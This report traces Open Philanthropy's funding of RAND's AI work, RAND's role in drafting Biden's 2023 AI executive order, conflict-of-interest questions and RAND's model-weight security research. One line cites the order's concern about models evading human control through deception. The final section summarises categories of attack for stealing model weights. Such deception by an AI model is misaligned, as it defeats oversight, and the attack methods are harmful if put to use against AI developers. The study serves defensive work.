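Other donors had paid to start Canary. In October 2024 the Audacious Project, a funding collaborative based at TED, the conference organization, raised about $38 million for it. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) puts METR's share at about $17 million, which leaves roughly $21 million, presumably for RAND. The collaborative's backers include the Gates Foundation and the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott, who give mostly to causes unrelated to AI.

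The 2027 goal in the Audacious Project's *Canary* is that any new AI system should be able to go through rigorous safety tests before release. RAND and METR planned to develop better tests, run them on AI systems, and share the results with policymakers and other researchers. Open Philanthropy lists the same three aims in describing its own gift.

Naming the program gave RAND less control over its agenda than it had under the earlier gifts, because Matheny could not simply move this money to the China center. But RAND and METR had already designed Canary and found other donors for it, so Open Philanthropy was joining their plan rather than imposing its own. Outsiders can also check on this gift in 2027 by asking whether new AI systems are going through such tests, while there is no comparable way to check on a general research fund.

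Matheny's discretionary money may have gone to similar work anyway. RAND's *Canary* credits the institute's own discretionary research funds with supporting research related to the program, but does not name the donors who supplied them.

### The fellowship

The training program Matheny started with the first gift became the Technology and Security Policy Fellowship. It was open to anyone from undergraduates to mid-career professionals, who could work full-time or part-time, at a RAND office or remotely. Fellows researched technology and security with guidance from RAND's policy experts. According to *Technology and Security Policy Fellows*, a listing on effective altruism's main website, they typically started with one year and could stay for up to two more. In a later version, the usual term is six months, with renewals for up to three years. A shorter first term lets RAND try out more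 people, but it is less attractive to someone leaving a secure job.

Under the earlier terms, fellows could also spend up to a day a week, on average, on research for RAND's clients. This was probably one of the more useful things the gifts paid for. A fellow who helps with a client's study learns what officials ask for and which answers they can use, and the client gets to know the fellow. The fellow may also come to see AI more as the client does, which some donors might not want.

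The effective altruism listing reached people who were likely to share Open Philanthropy's concerns already. RAND also advertised on ClearanceJobs, a site for people with US security clearances, for researchers to work on AI policy at TASP in Washington. That advertisement listed a secret clearance, a fixed term and a salary of $88,000 to $145,200. Recruiting from both groups is a reasonable way to get staff who understand AI and whom officials will trust, and it makes everyone at the center less likely to think alike.

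RAND's fellows work for RAND, while Horizon's fellows work in congressional offices and federal agencies. A legislator who reads a RAND fellow's report can see that it comes from an outside institute and look up who funds it. Such a report is a much weaker form of influence than having a fellow in the office who helps write the bill, and it is easier to defend.

### From TASP and Meselson to CAST

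RAND put most of this work in its Global and Emerging Risks division, whose first centers were TASP and the Meselson Center. TASP studied how technologies with both civilian and military uses, such as AI and biotechnology, change competition between countries and the threats they face. The Meselson Center worked to reduce risks from biological threats and emerging technologies.

TASP's founding director was Jeff Alstott, the researcher who had circulated a proposal for licensing advanced AI in April 2023. His career resembled Matheny's. According to SCAI's *Jeff Alstott* (2025), a profile from a Singapore conference on AI, he had been a program manager in the intelligence community and had then worked on technology at the National Security Council and the White House science office. While at TASP, he also ran a National Science Foundation program on technology forecasting and on getting better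 returns from research spending. The head of a center that depended on private gifts therefore also had a role inside a federal agency. Few outside researchers have that kind of access, and his came from his own career rather than from donors' money.

RAND merged the two centers on October 1, 2025, to form the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST). Its founding director, Sella Nevo, came to RAND from Google, where he had led a team that applied machine learning to humanitarian problems such as flood forecasting. In a RAND interview, *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), Nevo describes CAST's role as bringing together technologists, policymakers and national security officials. He thought it could do this because it understood the technology and had "credibility with the national security community." CAST was less than a year old at the time, so much of that credibility must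 have come from RAND's name and the people CAST had hired.

CAST has eight research areas:

- the security of AI systems and their use in cyberattacks
- the overlap between AI and biology
- resilience to biological catastrophes
- "mirror life", a hypothetical form of life built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules, which might endanger people, animals and plants
- the computing power that advanced AI needs, and how governments could use it as a tool of policy
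- AI's demand for energy
- law and policy on technology
- AI "analysts" that could do the center's own research faster

Most of these are close to Open Philanthropy's concerns, and none is mainly about discrimination, privacy or jobs. Matheny has said that RAND studies AI in nearly every area of policy, so researchers elsewhere in the institute may well cover those subjects. Still, donors have helped expand the part of RAND's AI research that deals with catastrophe and national security.

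RAND describes much of CAST's research as "independently initiated and supported by donors". In other words, no government client asked for it.

Not all of the work has been alarming. Shortly before the merger, researchers published a study of whether the US power grid could meet demand from AI by 2030. They found 66 barriers to expanding the grid and recommended remedies, including faster federal permitting, that could add between 92 and 297 gigawatts of capacity. Those changes would make it easier to build AI data centers, which some people who fear an AI catastrophe want to slow down. Another study, on protecting essential workers in a pandemic, recommended larger stockpiles of respirators and air cleaners, which would be useful whether or not AI played a part in the outbreak.

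### The rest of the division

The division also contains several smaller or more specialized groups, which RAND lists with their directors:

- The RAND China Research Center, under Jude Blanchette, studies China.
- The Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence, under Joel B. Predd, studies how AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks would affect relations between states.
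- The Center for Analysis of U.S. Grand Strategy, under Miranda Priebe, studies the country's broad aims abroad.
- The RAND Forecasting Initiative, under Marie Jones and Anthony Vassalo, works on predicting events that matter to policy.
- The Pardee Center for Longer Range Global Policy and the Future Human Condition, under Nidhi Kalra, looks further ahead.

Open Philanthropy names only one of these five, the China center, as a use of its AI gifts. It may have helped pay for others through the research fund, but crediting it with the whole division would be a mistake.

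Jim Mitre led the division until January 2026, when RAND (2026) made him chief research officer. He now runs RAND's research in the United States, sets its priorities and upholds its standards of quality and independence. His defense experience seems a better explanation for the promotion than the donors' influence. He had spent more than a decade in senior Pentagon jobs, had directed work on the 2018 National Defense Strategy and had advised the deputy secretary of defense on data and AI, which are obvious qualifications at an institute that runs three research centers for the Pentagon. Someone suspicious of the donors could still see their influence spreading, because the former head of the division that did the AI work they paid for now helps decide what everyone else studies.

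His successor also came from government. RAND's *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director* (2026) announced in March that Chorev would lead the division. He had been at RAND for a year, and before that he was principal deputy director of the State Department's policy planning staff.

### Other donors

RAND names 19 philanthropic supporters of the division, listing Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy's current name) and Good Ventures separately. Several others have close ties to effective altruism. Longview advises wealthy donors on catastrophic risks, while Founders Pledge and Effektiv Spenden direct donations to charities they judge to be especially effective. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has funded work on AI risk for many years. Longterm Wiki's online grant database entry *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center* records about $1.02 million for TASP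 in 2025 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, with Tallinn as the source.

The rest of the list is more varied and includes the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Li Lu Humanitarian Foundation, the Audacious Project, and Jacqueline Novogratz and her husband, Chris Anderson, who ran TED for many years. RAND gives no amounts, so it is unclear from the list how much the division relies on any one donor. Having more donors gives the division some protection if one withdraws, but it protects the choice of research questions less, because donors who share an outlook are likely to be interested in the same questions.

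### How much RAND depends on the gifts

Readers can compare the AI gifts with the rest of RAND's income using its audited *Consolidated Financial Statements*, which cover fiscal years running from October to September.

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Known AI gifts from Open Philanthropy, by award date | $24.0 million | $12.5 million |
| All contributions to RAND | $32.7 million | $96.7 million |
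| AI gifts as a share of contributions | 73% | 13% |
| RAND's total revenue | $510.7 million | $555.7 million |
| AI gifts as a share of total revenue | 4.7% | 2.2% |

In fiscal 2024, Open Philanthropy's AI gifts equaled nearly three quarters of the contributions RAND received, but less than 5 percent of its revenue. The share of revenue rises to slightly more than 5 percent if about $49 million in investment returns is excluded.

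These shares are rough, because RAND may not have recorded each gift in the year Open Philanthropy awarded it. When a donor makes an unconditional promise, RAND records the full amount at once, even if the donor will pay over several years. When a promise has conditions, RAND waits until it has met them, and limits on how it may use the money can count as conditions. RAND also records some foundation grants as "contracts and grants" rather than contributions. So it could have recorded the whole Canary gift in fiscal 2025, recorded it gradually, or recorded it under another heading.

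During fiscal 2025, RAND's managers found that they had wrongly treated some earlier contributions as restricted to a particular purpose and had been late to release others from time limits. To correct these mistakes and a related error, they moved $9.3 million from restricted to unrestricted assets in the 2024 accounts.

RAND as a whole relied more on philanthropy in fiscal 2025 than in fiscal 2024. The gift money it could spend, meaning unrestricted contributions plus restricted ones whose terms it had met, rose from $33.4 million to $69.6 million, or from about 7 percent to 13 percent of the revenue it was free to use. These gifts were for all purposes, including health research and the graduate school. Revenue from contracts and grants stayed at about $426 million. Gifts restricted to Global and Emerging Risks that RAND still held or expected to receive more than doubled over the year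 to $18.6 million.

In September 2025, RAND had yet to receive $51.3 million in promised contributions, of which about 68 percent, or roughly $35 million, was due from a single donor. A year earlier, two donors together accounted for about 57 percent of a smaller total. RAND does not name any of these donors in its accounts or say what the 2025 donor's money is for.

The federal government is still far more important to RAND than any donor. Federal agencies supplied 92 percent of its US contract and grant revenue in fiscal 2025, up from 89 percent the year before. That figure excludes gifts, investment returns and overseas work. Even if every contract and grant had been American, federal money would have been at most about $392 million, or 71 percent of total revenue. RAND would have had to shrink its AI work if Open Philanthropy had stopped giving, but it might have lost most of the organization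 if the government had stopped buying research. Its president therefore has a strong financial reason to keep officials happy, even when a donor is paying for the research.

The same gifts are much larger relative to the size of a single center. A recent RAND job advertisement describes CAST's AI security work as two teams with more than 15 researchers. RAND advertised TASP salaries with a midpoint of about $117,000. If benefits and overhead double that cost, the $6 million gift of August 2024 would pay for 15 researchers for more than a year and a half.

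## 2023–2024: RAND's part in the executive order on AI

On October 30, 2023, six months after Open Philanthropy's first discretionary gift to RAND, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence. RAND researchers had sent the White House drafts, mainly for Section 4, which covers the largest AI models. Critics soon argued that a donor worried about AI catastrophe had in effect paid for influence over federal policy. There is good evidence that RAND supplied drafts, but much weaker evidence that Open Philanthropy's wishes had much to do with them.

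### What the order required

Most of the order told federal agencies what to do, but Section 4 also placed duties on private companies. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the official text in the Federal Register, defines a "dual-use foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and works in many contexts. The model must also perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security, or be easy to modify so that it does. The examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A model still counted if its developer had added safeguards against these uses, presumably because people can sometimes remove them.

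Nobody can be sure what a model will do before it exists, so the order also set a threshold that developers can calculate in advance. They had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, which are single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The Secretary of Commerce was supposed to replace these temporary thresholds with better technical criteria.

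A company above the threshold, or planning to cross it, had to keep the government informed about:

- its training plans, and how it protected the training process from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company protected them from theft
- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done about them

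The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards, had 270 days to produce guidance on such tests. Until then, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on a few subjects, including biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and whether a model could copy itself.

Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. The cutoff was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second in one data center. At full speed, such a cluster would take about 12 days to reach 10^26 operations. Real training runs achieve only part of the theoretical maximum, so a month is more realistic. The government would therefore have known, before training began, who had enough computing power to train a covered model in weeks.

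Biden based the reporting rules on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defense. He used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to have the Commerce Department propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreigner who rented their computers to train a large model that might be useful for cyberattacks.

The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, argued that this stretched the Defense Production Act well beyond its purpose. Earlier presidents had used it for tangible shortages and production crises. The objection has some force, since collecting information about models that companies might train in the future does not address a shortage. But Biden used the act only to collect information and did not claim the power to stop a company from training or releasing a model. He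 would almost certainly have needed a new law from Congress to require licenses for AI developers. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes.

### The evidence that RAND took part

In mid-December 2023, Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that RAND staff had shaped parts of the order, and that some of them had come from the Biden administration the year before. He had written in October about the Horizon fellows and the licensing proposal that RAND's Jeff Alstott had sent around Congress. He then obtained a recording of a RAND staff meeting at which other employees raised concerns about RAND's work on AI. Schreckinger (2023), in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, interviewed him about his reporting on RAND for Politico's technology newsletter.

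Senator Ted Cruz raised RAND's role in the order in a letter to Matheny on September 13, 2024, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. Relying on Politico, Cruz wrote that days before Biden signed the order, Matheny had acknowledged that RAND helped the White House draft it. A RAND spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions, but Politico reported that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in Section 4.

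Cruz was a hostile critic with an election seven weeks away, and parts of his letter are wrong or badly exaggerated. He claimed that the order let officials monitor every company developing an AI model, or even considering it, but the reporting rules applied only above the thresholds. He described Open Philanthropy as the charitable arm of AI companies, although Moskovitz and Tuna supply most of its money. He also treated Section 4 as a plan to control speech. Its closest provisions to that, on labeling and detecting AI-made content, call for studies and for guidance to agencies about their own publications. These mistakes are a reason to distrust Cruz's interpretation, but not his account of the drafting, which came from Politico and has been partly confirmed by RAND.

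A RAND spokesperson told Fox News in September 2025 that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, and that RAND's researchers had provided technical expertise and analysis when policymakers asked for it (*Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump’s AI agenda*).

This can be consistent with the earlier evidence. Matheny reportedly told people that RAND had helped, which is different from saying that he had written anything himself. "No role" may well be accurate in the narrow sense that he drafted no text and attended no drafting meetings. But Matheny led the institute, decided how to spend the gifts and had publicly argued for similar policies. Bordelon reported in October 2023 that Matheny had recommended licensing for advanced AI to the House Science Committee and in the Washington Post. White House officials who asked RAND for help on this subject would have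 known roughly what its president thought.

In the 2025 statement, RAND also described its role as more passive than it had earlier, with researchers answering officials' technical questions rather than making the initial recommendation for a rule. They could have done both, because officials often ask outsiders for recommendations, but RAND stressed the more modest role after the White House had changed hands.

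### Alstott's six recommendations

Cruz's most specific claim was that the order contained all six policy recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress. The official, Alstott, testified to a Senate subcommittee on emerging threats on September 19, 2023, less than six weeks before Biden signed the order. *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) describes the recommendations in enough detail to compare them with Section 4.

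| Alstott's recommendation | What the order did | How close |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of large computing clusters must report them, secure them and know who is running very large computations on them | Owners must report them; planned identity checks covered only foreign cloud customers; no security standard for clusters | Partly |
| Developers must keep powerful models secure, perhaps above 10^26 operations | Developers above 10^26 operations must tell the government how they protect their models | Same number, weaker duty |
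| Independent assessors must check models before, during and after training, and unsafe models could be held back | Developers must report their own test results; agencies write guidance and build testing tools | Loosely |
| A "safe harbor" in which companies and government can share safety problems | Nothing in Section 4 | No match |
| Sellers of gene synthesis services and machines must know their customers | Government standards for screening customers; sellers are encouraged to follow them | Close, but mostly voluntary |
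| Sellers must screen synthetic genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | Government standards for screening sequences; no set length | Close, but mostly voluntary |

Cruz's claim is false if taken literally. The order addressed the subjects of five of the recommendations, but in each case it called for less than Alstott had.

The biggest gap is in the third row. Alstott compared his proposal to the way the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches. Assessors would estimate the risks before training began, test the model at regular intervals during training, and review it rigorously before release. If they found the model insufficiently safe, it could be held until the developer fixed the problem. Under the order, a company chose its own testers, sent in the results and could release the model the next day.

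The order did not create an inspectorate, but it asked the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways of regulating models that might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, including requirements for safety evaluations. Those recommendations could later have led to something like Alstott's scheme.

Alstott wanted a safe harbor that would let companies tell each other and the government about dangerous behavior in their systems without getting into trouble for it, and then work on solutions. Section 4 of the order has companies report to the government, but it doesn't protect them when they do or give them a channel for passing the lessons to other companies. Its advisory board on AI safety and security was supposed to improve incident response in critical infrastructure, but it is not a safe harbor.

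The order's cutoff for reporting clusters also matches Alstott's example only loosely. Alstott gave more than 10,000 advanced AI chips as an example of a cluster large enough to report. The leading AI chip of 2023, Nvidia's H100, performs about 10^15 operations per second at the precision then usual for training, so a cluster would have needed around 100,000 of them to reach the order's cutoff, roughly ten times Alstott's figure.

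The order came closest to Alstott's position on gene synthesis, the manufacture of DNA from a digital sequence. It directed the White House science office to set standards for checking what customers order and who they are. NIST was to work with industry on specifications for the screening, and the Department of Homeland Security was to stress-test it. Sellers did not have to comply, but researchers with federal life-science funding would have to buy from sellers that did. Many customers depend on federal grants, so this probably gave sellers a strong reason to comply. It would have done little about sellers that did not want these customers, which is a weakness if the worry is terrorism.

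The most striking match is the number 10^26. Alstott had suggested it as a threshold several times larger than any AI system made before, so the rules would have covered future models but probably no existing ones. The White House may have gotten the figure from RAND, but his testimony doesn't prove it. RAND staff and White House officials were in contact around that time, so Alstott could have been repeating a number that officials had already chosen. They could also have chosen it independently, since a round power of ten slightly above the largest existing models is an obvious threshold.

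### Who else wanted these rules

Much of what Alstott recommended was already under discussion. *Advanced Technology* (2023), the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's record of the hearing, opens with statements two senators made before any witness spoke. Mitt Romney listed ideas he had heard in earlier briefings. One was to have experts test new AI systems for possible abuse before release and delay the launch until developers had fixed the flaws. Another was to track the powerful chips that AI needs and restrict where they go, though Romney was unsure whether tracking them was realistic. Those two ideas cover a good part of Alstott's first and third recommendations.

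Others had called for stricter rules than the order imposed. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed requiring companies to get a license to work on advanced AI, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had urged Congress to adopt licensing. The White House had already obtained voluntary promises from seven leading AI companies in July 2023 to let outsiders test their models, protect unreleased model weights and share information about risks. On gene synthesis, the order told officials to build on existing government guidance.

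Even so, some of these ideas may have reached Romney and others from RAND. Alstott had sent his licensing proposal around Congress by April 2023. If a senator's staff read it that spring, a statement from the senator in September repeating the proposal is poor evidence of independent support. RAND was one of several sources, and nobody outside the drafting process can say how much of Section 4 would have been different without it. Most likely, the administration would have written some kind of reporting rule anyway, and RAND's drafts influenced the details.

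The same caution applies to Alstott's effect on the hearing, because he was testifying to senators who were already alarmed about AI. Bordelon quoted Romney's remark that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". But Romney had said in his opening statement that he was more terrified of AI than hopeful about it, and the subcommittee's chair, Maggie Hassan, agreed that she was more focused on the dangers.

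The choice of witnesses is better evidence for Bordelon's picture of a network. Of the three, Alstott came from RAND and Dewey Murdick from CSET, which Open Philanthropy had funded almost entirely. The third, Gregory Allen, came from another think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies. He spoke about cheap armed drones, engineered pathogens and forged media. On pathogens, he cited the American biological weapons program of the Second World War, which employed about 4,000 people, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which completed many of the same steps in the 1990s with a handful of trained scientists, though its attempts failed.

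### Did the donor's aims pass through RAND?

Open Philanthropy feared AI catastrophe and gave RAND a lot of money in 2023, and RAND staff then helped write rules aimed at catastrophic risks. Cruz and other critics inferred that Open Philanthropy had used RAND to get its views into the order. The facts also fit a simpler explanation, that Matheny and Alstott already held these views and would have offered them to the White House whoever funded RAND.

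The timing supports the simpler explanation. Matheny and Alstott went straight from the Biden White House to RAND, as Bordelon told Schreckinger. Matheny arrived before Open Philanthropy's first gift, and Alstott had a detailed licensing proposal ready in the month of the gift. They already had their opinions and their White House contacts, so they didn't need a donor to introduce them to their former colleagues.

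In the letter, Cruz offered no evidence that Open Philanthropy had asked for, read or approved the drafts. Open Philanthropy had little reason to do so, given how much it trusted Matheny.

The gifts could still have made a difference by paying for people's time. A president with several million dollars to spend on AI can hire more researchers and let a senior one spend weeks on an executive order without billing a client. If RAND would otherwise have had one person working part-time on the subject, the money bought a good deal of influence, although nobody told anyone what to write. Whether the gifts had this effect depends on who paid for the hours spent on the drafts. An agency could have ordered the work under one of RAND's government contracts, or RAND could have used its own funds or gift money. The public evidence does not settle who paid, which would be the most useful fact for judging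 the affair.

### Objectivity, and what RAND's assurance covers

Some RAND employees worried that their institute was being used to put effective altruist ideas into policy. Schreckinger described a wave of internal concern, which may be too strong for complaints by an unknown number of people out of a large staff. But these employees had no obvious reason to harm RAND, and they depended on its reputation. A researcher on health or education policy gains nothing from AI gifts and could lose a good deal if officials start to think that RAND's conclusions are for sale.

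RAND says that donors do not set its conclusions. In October 2023 its spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, told Bordelon that the year's gifts had no bearing on RAND's recommendations about long-term AI dangers. Bordelon put those gifts at more than $15 million for AI and biosecurity together. Hiday's statement is plausible, since even Bordelon, who was critical of the arrangement, told Schreckinger that Open Philanthropy usually attaches few conditions beyond naming an area it would like studied.

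That condition worried Bordelon. He argued that if enough money goes to a single area, think tanks across Washington will all say that AI catastrophe is the main problem of the age, and each will take the others' agreement as confirmation. RAND's promise about its conclusions would not prevent this, because it does not cover independence in choosing what to study.

Like Alstott's licensing proposal, the drafts may have skipped RAND's normal review. Alstott's written testimony carries a notice that the opinions are his alone and that testimony is not a research publication, though RAND witnesses routinely draw on its research. Alstott told the senators that existing AI models could already help people outside governments carry out biological attacks that would cause pandemics. This was a very strong claim to make in September 2023, and he cited no study for it. A reviewer would probably have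 asked for evidence. Draft text for an executive order is even further from a reviewed study than testimony is.

### "Technical assistance" or "influence operation"

An AI researcher told Politico that RAND had gone beyond a "technical assistance operation" and become an "influence operation", according to Liberty Nation, a conservative news site. The researcher argued that RAND had been the first to recommend key provisions, when it should only have helped the administration draft and carry out its own priorities.

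RAND did not really deny the factual part of the researcher's complaint. Its spokesperson, Hiday, described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions, which is close to what the researcher was complaining about. He defended the work as ordinary, saying in a statement that RAND exists to study the critical topics of the day and to share its research. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) quotes the statement in part.

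Hiday is right that think tanks recommend policies all the time, and few people object when they do it in a published report. "Influence operation" is a loaded phrase that suggests deception, and there is no sign that the White House was confused about whom it was dealing with. But the public could not see what RAND had sent. Opponents can answer a published recommendation, and reporters can look up who funds its author. If a think tank's staff send draft text privately to former colleagues, other people find out only if someone leaks a recording. RAND could have removed most of this objection by publishing the drafts, or a summary of them, once Biden had signed the order, though the White House might have refused permission, since officials tend to guard their deliberations.

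### Whether the order neglected present harms

Some critics feared that attention to catastrophe would distract from the harms AI already causes. Bordelon also told Schreckinger that Open Philanthropy funds so much of this field that think tank staff who disagree with its priorities are reluctant to say so on the record. This is hard to check, because people who keep quiet leave little evidence. The two critics Bordelon quoted by name, Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, both worked at universities, which fits his account, but two people are a small sample.

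Bordelon also described a darker theory, that technology funders promote talk of the end of civilization to distract legislators from rules on privacy, bias and copyright that would cost the companies more. He did not fully endorse it, and acknowledged that even critics think most effective altruists sincerely believe in the danger.

The text of the order only partly supports the critics, because it covers more than catastrophic risk. Safety and security is one of eight guiding principles, which also include support for workers, civil rights, consumer protection and privacy. The purpose statement mentions fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation before national security.

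The critics have a point about what the order required. It mostly told agencies to use existing powers on discrimination and consumer protection, but on dangerous models it used the Defense Production Act to place a new duty on companies. The order therefore took stronger action on RAND's subject, though that may be because the Act is about national defense and could hardly have supported a rule on biased hiring software.

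RAND also worked on present harms. In April 2024 it published a paper on how generative AI might spread false information. It warned that a new president could overturn the executive order and suggested that Congress consider more permanent laws. Cruz cited the paper as evidence that RAND wanted to censor Americans. He also objected to contracts that the Department of Homeland Security had given RAND in 2021 and 2022 for research on misinformation. Some critics thought RAND spent too much time on catastrophe, while Cruz attacked it for both that and its work on misinformation.

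### The ties to Anthropic

While RAND staff were working on rules for AI developers, RAND's president, Matheny, was a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which one of those developers, Anthropic, had set up to make itself weigh the public interest alongside its investors' profits. Anthropic's board chose him as one of five initial trustees after a year-long search. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust holds a special class of stock that would let it elect a majority of the board within four years. Anthropic announced the trust on September 19, 2023, the day Alstott testified.

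Anthropic's trustees had no financial interest in the company. Hiday said that RAND had reviewed Matheny's seat for potential conflicts, and he called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee". That addresses the concern that Matheny might profit from the order, but it does less to address divided loyalty. A trustee has a duty to help the company pursue its mission, and Anthropic's mission includes developing advanced AI as well as making it safe. Someone with that duty may find it harder to recommend a rule that would badly damage the company, even without a financial stake in it.

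Matheny stepped down as a trustee in December 2023, about six weeks after Biden signed the order. Anthropic said he did so to avoid potential conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work. Cruz wrongly wrote in September 2024 that Matheny was still a trustee. Cruz also named Tasha McCauley, an adjunct researcher at RAND who had sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023.

Open Philanthropy had closer ties to Anthropic than RAND did. Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND in April and October 2023, was one of Anthropic's four directors at the time, though Open Philanthropy said he had no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once shared a home with her brother Dario, the company's chief executive. Moskovitz told Bordelon that he invested in Anthropic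 for the same reason he did his nonprofit work, to address safety and security as powerful AI came to market. He was probably sincere, but a shared aim makes it harder to argue that the investment and the grants were unrelated.

The order probably did not help Anthropic much. Reporting costs little for a company that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations, and smaller rivals were exempt, so the rules did not keep newcomers out. Licensing might have protected the leading companies, as Raji argued, but the order did not include it. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had said in June 2023 that he opposed licensing because it looked like picking winners.

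The Washington Examiner reports that Moskovitz gave his Anthropic stake to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict, but he did so only in 2025, after Trump had revoked the order. In the fall of 2023, RAND's president was an Anthropic trustee, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker was an Anthropic director, and Moskovitz was an Anthropic investor. RAND and Open Philanthropy could defend each of these ties on its own, but together they made it much easier for opponents to dismiss the research.

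### Congress asks questions

Members of the House Science Committee from both parties were the first to react. On December 14, 2023, they wrote to NIST about its plans to fund outside research connected with its new US AI Safety Institute, which would test advanced models. Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* reports that they were concerned about a planned partnership with RAND. They criticized NIST for lacking transparency and not announcing a competitive process for the grants. They also doubted the quality of much outside research on AI safety and complained that its authors often hid behind secrecy.

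Besides their procedural point, the lawmakers wrote that experts disagreed significantly about how to define or measure AI safety, according to a WIRED article that AIPressRoom republished. If there is no settled way to measure it, whoever gets the first grants will have a large say in how everyone measures it later. NIST's spokesperson, Jennifer Huergo, said that the agency had received the letter and would respond through the appropriate channels. On December 19, NIST publicly asked outside experts and companies for advice on evaluating and red-teaming AI models, though it is unclear whether the letter prompted this.

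This was a different kind of conflict from the one over Open Philanthropy. RAND staff had worked on the section of the order that gave NIST its new duties on AI testing, and RAND then stood to receive money from NIST for research in that area. An institute with many clients can easily end up in this position without planning to, and RAND had relevant expertise. NIST would normally have held an open competition to show that it was choosing RAND for that expertise. Members of both parties signed the letter, so the concern was harder to attribute to partisanship than Cruz's.

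Cruz wrote to Matheny nine months later and gave him two weeks to explain RAND's role in detail and to name everyone at RAND who had worked on the order or advised the government about it. He also asked for the names of everyone who had joined RAND from the federal government since Biden signed the order, and of everyone another organization had paid to work at RAND since January 2021. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship Agenda* (2024) also mentions a request for a list of meetings. Cruz was in the minority and could not force RAND to answer. In January 2025 his party took control of the Senate, and he became chairman of the Commerce Committee.

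## 2023–2026: research on model security, biological misuse and testing

Under the 2023 executive order, developers of the largest AI models had to tell the government how they protected their model weights, but the order did not specify how much protection was enough. RAND researchers were already studying that question and running an experiment on whether language models help people plan biological attacks, one of the main fears behind the order. Readers can use these studies and the later testing program to check whether the donors' money affected RAND's findings.

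### How to steal a model

In 2024, RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo, Jeff Alstott and four colleagues, for security teams at AI companies and the officials who deal with them. An interim version from 2023 listed RAND's president, Jason Matheny, among its authors.

The researchers concentrated on weights because a thief who copies them gets nearly everything the developer paid for. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running a model like it costs less than a cent per thousand words. A thief could also run the copy without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. Weights are also easier to guard than a model's design because they fill terabytes of storage and few employees need to read them directly, whereas an engineer can memorize a design.

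Much of the evidence came from interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen worked at leading AI companies, and four more used to. Six were national security officials who specialized in information security. The experts RAND thanks by name include Anne Neuberger, then the senior cybersecurity official at the National Security Council, and Chris Inglis, the first national cyber director. A new institute would probably have had trouble getting help from people like these, although Matheny's and Alstott's years in the White House may have helped as much as RAND's name did.

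From the interviews and published cases, the researchers compiled 38 methods of attack in nine categories:

- running unauthorized code, for example through a flaw in software that the company has not updated
- using an employee's credentials, perhaps after tricking the employee into revealing a password
- breaking the system that controls who may see what
- going around the main defenses, for example by finding a less secure copy of the weights
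- attacks specific to AI, such as using a model's answers to train an imitation
- eavesdropping, or reaching networks that have no connection to the internet
- getting physical access, by anything from a small planted device to an armed break-in
- tampering with the equipment or software that a company buys
- human intelligence, such as bribing an employee or getting a spy hired

Attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods somewhere. Some are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker remote control of a device. A company that defends itself well against one category of attack may still be vulnerable to the other eight.

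The researchers then sorted attackers into five categories by their resources. The lowest category is amateurs, the middle one includes hackers, disgruntled employees and terrorists, and the highest is a state's best-funded operations against a chosen target. Experts estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how likely each kind of attacker was to succeed with each method against an average technology company with basic security.

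These estimates helped to define five security levels. A company at level 3, for example, should hold off attackers in the third category. If a method scores 1 for the first three categories but 2 for the fourth, the defense against it belongs in level 4. Eight of the 38 methods are beyond attackers in the first three categories but open to those in one or both of the top two. A company therefore needs to defend against those eight only if it worries about foreign intelligence services as well as criminals.

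Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and the researchers describe the scores as a rough center of opinion rather than a true average. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking, weaker attackers and the danger from a company's own employees. They disagreed much more about what the most capable states can do, which levels 4 and 5 depend on. States keep their best operations secret, so the researchers thought they were more likely to have underestimated the threat than exaggerated it.

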